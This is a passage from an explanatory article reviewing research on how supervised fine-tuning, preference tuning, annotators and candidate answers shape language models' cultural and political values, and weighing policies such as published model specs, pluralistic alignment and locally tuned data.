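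Refusals also complicate the results. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the one about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that such questions separate cultures the most on the map. They are also the questions that safety training is most likely to make a model avoid.

A model can also avoid taking sides without refusing. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with respondents to a European survey and finds that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tend to answer at the middle of the scale. This may make them look closer to people who hold moderate views or avoid extreme answers. Across models, answers matched those of Swedish respondents best and Bulgarian respondents worst. With such large differences within Europe, "Western" may be too broad a label for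 the opinions that models resemble.

### Opinions about countries

Ryan and colleagues also tested how Starling's reward model rates different countries. For each of the 554 Reddit questions, such as which country has the best flag, they prepared a one-sentence answer with a gap for the country's name. The reward model scored every answer with each of 181 countries in the gap. The researchers ranked the countries by score, reversed the order for unflattering questions, such as which country someone never wants to visit, and averaged each country's ranks.

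The reward model ranked only Morocco above the United States. Its order for the 21 countries in a 2023 Gallup poll of American adults was close to the public's, with a rank correlation of 0.849, where 1 would mean the same order. Britain, Canada, Japan and France were near the top of both lists, and North Korea was near the bottom.

The full ranking looks less American. Botswana came fifth, Senegal seventh and Tunisia ninth, while Canada came 49th and Germany 117th, two places below Jordan. The researchers compared the ranking only with American opinion, and people in many other countries might also prefer Canada to North Korea. The correlation therefore shows that the reward model's ranking of these 21 countries was similar to Americans' ranking, but not that it was distinctively American.

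Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries again for every language model, this time by how predictable each answer was to the model. Starling's ranking had little in common with its reward model's but closely resembled that of Mistral, its base model. Other models built on Mistral also had similar rankings to one another, as did models built on Llama 2, regardless of how they were tuned.

The researchers' explanation is that preference tuning changes only the kinds of answers that come up during training. If the training prompts rarely ask for opinions about countries, the reward model's preferences about countries can't influence the assistant, so it keeps its base model's preferences. On this view, the choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of judges. The explanation is plausible, but the two rankings also measure different things. A sentence about France may be easy to predict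 because people often write about France, whether or not they praise it.

This result makes the survey shift harder to explain. Tuning changed the survey answers but left the country rankings much the same, even though questions about the morality of alcohol are probably rare in tuning data too. Perhaps training on everyday requests affects a model's answers to moral questions but not its opinions about countries. Or tuning may mainly have changed how the models respond to lettered options, which would affect the survey scores but not the predictability of a sentence about flags.

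## Whose values does tuning encode, and whose should it encode?

The people who judge a model's answers may not explain the shift towards American opinion. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT lived in Southeast Asia as well as the United States, and Ryan told Stanford HAI that annotators often come from Southeast Asia. Three of the four assistants in the 2024 study learned from GPT-4's judgements instead of people's, and Yi moved towards American opinion without any preference tuning. Ryan's team suspected that part of the annotation process was biased, but left that question for later work.

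### Who judges the answers

The choice of raters makes some difference. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's replies to prompts about gender, then tuned separate models on different groups' ratings. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than models tuned on men's.

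GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so these gaps partly reflect how closely its scoring matches each group's idea of a good answer. People in the same group also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The instructions judges receive may also influence their rankings more than their own values do. A contractor in Southeast Asia who ranks answers by OpenAI's guidelines may pass on OpenAI's idea of a good answer instead of her own.

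### Example answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of experiment that Ryan and colleagues had left to others. They tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with three to eight billion parameters, on different data and saved copies along the way. Each copy answered 550 questions on eleven topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The questions came from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities.

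Two popular datasets for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shifted the smallest Llama model's stance on immigration differently. Training on WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the model's neutral score by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, raised its neutral score by only one point and its support for immigration by 15.

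About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were already neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were already supportive. Yet developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

Preference tuning usually had much less effect than SFT and left the stances from SFT in place. Bhatia and colleagues tested PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the SFT model as a reference. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback, which was used to train Zephyr and Tülu 2, and HH-RLHF, which contains judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. They attribute the small effect to the preferred and rejected answers usually taking a similar stance and differing in length, tone or style. If both answers welcome immigration, for example, training the model to prefer the clearer one gives it no reason to change its stance.

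There were exceptions in one set of results for UltraFeedback, where support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. The researchers call the changes in this set minimal, but both increases are larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

To see whether preference tuning could change stances if the data allowed it, the researchers had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for a position and one against. When they applied DPO to the Llama model tuned on WildChat, support for immigration rose by 53 points if the supportive answers were preferred. When they swapped the labels, opposition rose by 46 points. The corresponding changes for abortion were 84 and 90 points.

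PPO barely changed the same model's stance on immigration, probably because of its penalty for diverging from the SFT version. PPO seems to have had much more effect on models tuned on Alpaca, but the paper lists identical stance changes for a Llama model and a Qwen model on every topic, so at least one list is probably wrong.

Preference tuning can therefore change a model's opinions, but judges rarely have to choose between opinions in ordinary preference data. That fits Yi and the 2024 study, where most of the dialect gap appeared during SFT. Bhatia and colleagues also point to a 2026 post by Engels, Conmy and colleagues, who found that SFT drives the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini, so the pattern may not be limited to small open models. None of this explains why answers moved towards Americans' answers in particular, because *Value Drifts* measures support and opposition, not similarity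 to any country.

### The answers on offer

Some users who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model only writes secular replies, the people judging them can't choose a religious one, even if they are devout.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests in a local language and picked one of four answers to each. Three of the answers expressed different values, and the fourth was an ordinary reply from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers placed people's choices on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, then did the same for replies from 21 models.

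In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced answers but spread into all four quarters of the map. The models' English replies were almost all in the secular, self-expressive quarter, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. Their replies in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, though less strongly, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional answers.

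The 41% figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. About 70% of the requests concerned these two axes, so each person's position on an axis rests on roughly seven choices. Chance alone would spread such scores widely, but it would affect the models' scores less because the researchers averaged them over all the requests. But chance can't explain why all 21 models fell on the same side.

Developers usually collect candidate answers by sampling from a model several times independently. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability $p$, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is

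$$1-(1-p)^4.$$

On average, only 15% of the sets of four answers contained a traditional one, which corresponds to about one traditional answer in 25. Zhang and colleagues instead propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model for all four answers at once, with the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with an answer stressing economic and physical security rose from 30% to 53%.

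The prompt named none of these values, so the models could already express them but seldom did by default. Tuning on such sets taught models all four kinds of preference better than tuning on answers sampled from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Their results also suggest that Bhatia and colleagues found so little disagreement within preference pairs because the models that write the answers tend to share the same values.

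### Pretraining text and borrowed answers

Some of a model's preferences come from pretraining. In the 2024 study, each assistant ranked countries much as its base model had. But pretraining can't fully explain the survey shift, because the base models' answers started out closer to those of Nigerians than to those of Americans. Pretraining may have supplied American answers that tuning then made more likely.

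Developers also borrow values from other companies' assistants, often without meaning to. Bhatia and colleagues found that 62% of the 500 neutral WildChat conversations they examined were refusals, which GPT-3.5 tended to produce. Models trained on these conversations also learned to avoid taking sides. The ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 conversations used to train Tülu, Starling and Zephyr may have passed on OpenAI's choices in the same way.

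Borrowing of this kind might partly explain why a model's country of origin matters so little. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compared small models from the United States, Poland and China with World Values Survey respondents in three countries. No model favoured its home country, and the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese respondents worst of all.

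The evidence for example answers is the strongest, because Bhatia and colleagues changed them while keeping the base model the same.

### One set of rules for everyone

A developer who knows where a model's values come from still has to decide whose values it should have. The simplest policy is to give everyone the same defaults. A good argument for this is that a woman who asks whether she may leave a violent husband shouldn't get a different answer because of the country she writes from. A single published standard is also easier for outsiders to check than thousands of separate ratings.

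The largest developers now publish such standards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior". Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values Anthropic intends Claude to have in *Claude's Constitution*. They write that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior.

The main objection is that a company chooses the values and applies them to people who had no say. Ali and colleagues criticize fixed principles for bypassing disagreement among people. They follow the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued in 2020 that the central problem is finding a fair process for deciding whose values count.

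Public consultation is one such process. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified parts of the Model Spec in September 2025 after one it calls "collective alignment". People can object to a written rule before it affects them, which they can't do with a contractor's ranking.

Consultation also raises the problem of who takes part. The trade site Maginative, in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, reported that OpenAI's initial studies were not representative but had already led to some changes. OpenAI also decides which suggestions to adopt. Its summary of the latest update, from August 2026, mentions teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, but not cultural differences. If models learn their stances mostly from example answers, a rule will have little effect unless the examples follow it.

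### Several views, or the user's own

Common defaults can still leave users a choice. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, and users can override the lowest level, called guidelines, without saying so. If someone asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate, it may swear. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI said it puts as many instructions as possible at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. Context and the user's history can also override a guideline, so a user's British spelling could be reason enough to reply in British spelling.

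In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues proposed a more general approach called pluralistic alignment. As Ali and colleagues summarize it, a model could offer several reasonable answers, let people steer it toward a particular perspective, or match the spread of opinion in a population. If asked whether drinking alcohol is acceptable, the first kind of model would describe religious and secular views. The second would answer from an Islamic perspective if the user wanted that. The third, if matched to Jordan's population, would answer "unacceptable" 86% of the time.

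If an assistant presented the range of reasonable views on a question, people who disagree could all use it without adopting its opinions. But someone would still have to decide which views are reasonable, and a person who wants advice may not want a survey of opinion.

Steering a model toward local values only helps people who know to ask for it. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Tao and colleagues, who brought later GPT models closer to local values for 71% to 81% of countries by naming the country in the prompt. The models' default values remained Western. Having a model guess a user's values from their dialect or location instead would be stereotyping.

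More seriously, matching national opinion can entrench the majority's views against minorities. A Jordanian who sees nothing wrong with alcohol would usually get the majority's view from such a model. The model would also condemn gay users most often in the countries where they already face the most disapproval. Nationality is also a poor guide to what a person wants. In all five countries that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, a substantial share of people fell in each quarter of the map.

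Minority views can disappear during rating too. If two people find an answer harmless and a third finds it toxic, a majority vote records it as harmless. Ali and colleagues found that tuning models on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than tuning them on majority votes. The dissenting ratings evidently contained useful information about toxicity, but the result doesn't show that the dissenters would recognize their own values in the tuned model.

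### Local data

Another option is to have local people tune models for their own communities. They know things a distant developer would miss and can judge answers in their own language.

For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) gathered 3,490 questions about culture, mostly Chinese, Arab and Japanese, on topics such as customs, proverbs and social norms. Native speakers rated answers from nine models, and the researchers used the best and worst answers to each question for preference tuning. After tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's average score on Chinese questions rose from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 10. In most comparisons, this local data worked better than general preference datasets 3 to 17 times its size.

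Preference tuning on local judgements helped least where a model was weakest to begin with. It raised Mistral 7B's score on Japanese questions only from 2.34 to 2.35. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had trained further on Japanese text scored 5.7, compared with 2.6 for the original, and preference tuning then added another 0.3. For a community with little text in the pretraining data, adding local text may therefore help more than using local judges.

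Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers supplied the main judgements, which raises the question of who speaks for a culture. A second group of native speakers largely agreed with them. That agreement is reassuring for questions about proverbs or table manners, which often have something close to a right answer, but it is weak evidence on divorce or abortion, where two people can't represent the Arab world. A local developer could also impose the views of a government or a dominant group.

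Improving a model for some groups can make others the worst served. Czolgowski and Iyasele tuned Bielik, a Polish model, on the five demographic groups whose survey answers it matched worst. The mismatch fell by 16.8%, and all five groups benefited. But after tuning, elderly Chinese people replaced elderly Americans as the worst-served groups.

### What the 2024 study recommends

Ryan and colleagues do not endorse any of these policies. Their first recommendation is openness about every step of tuning, including who the annotators were and which kinds of prompts the developers chose. They note that OpenAI described its annotators for InstructGPT, but that most later developers of human-written preference data have not described theirs. Where GPT-4 was the judge, there are no annotators to describe, so a useful disclosure would have to include the judge model, its instructions and the source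 of the example answers.

They also recommend including some multilingual examples in SFT, since a small share seemed to help many languages, and choosing SFT data and preference-tuning prompts carefully. Experiments by Bhatia and colleagues support the advice about SFT data, and those by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the candidate answers should be chosen carefully too.

Ryan and colleagues warn developers against training models on their opinion data. They consider it harmful to choose particular answers to the survey or Reddit questions and train a model to give them. Such training could also hide the problem, because a model might learn to match Nigerians' answers to 245 survey questions but treat Nigerian users no better in conversation. Ziaei's results are another reason for caution, because further training on survey data made the simulated Nigerian answers in that study even less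 varied.

The researchers assume that speakers benefit when models understand their dialect better, but they acknowledge that this understanding can also serve surveillance and targeted harassment. They want people outside technology to help govern these systems. Kou and colleagues similarly hold that speakers should decide whether a model answers them in their dialect. A developer can't infer that choice from the way someone writes, because a person who writes in African American English may still prefer and trust a reply in standard English.
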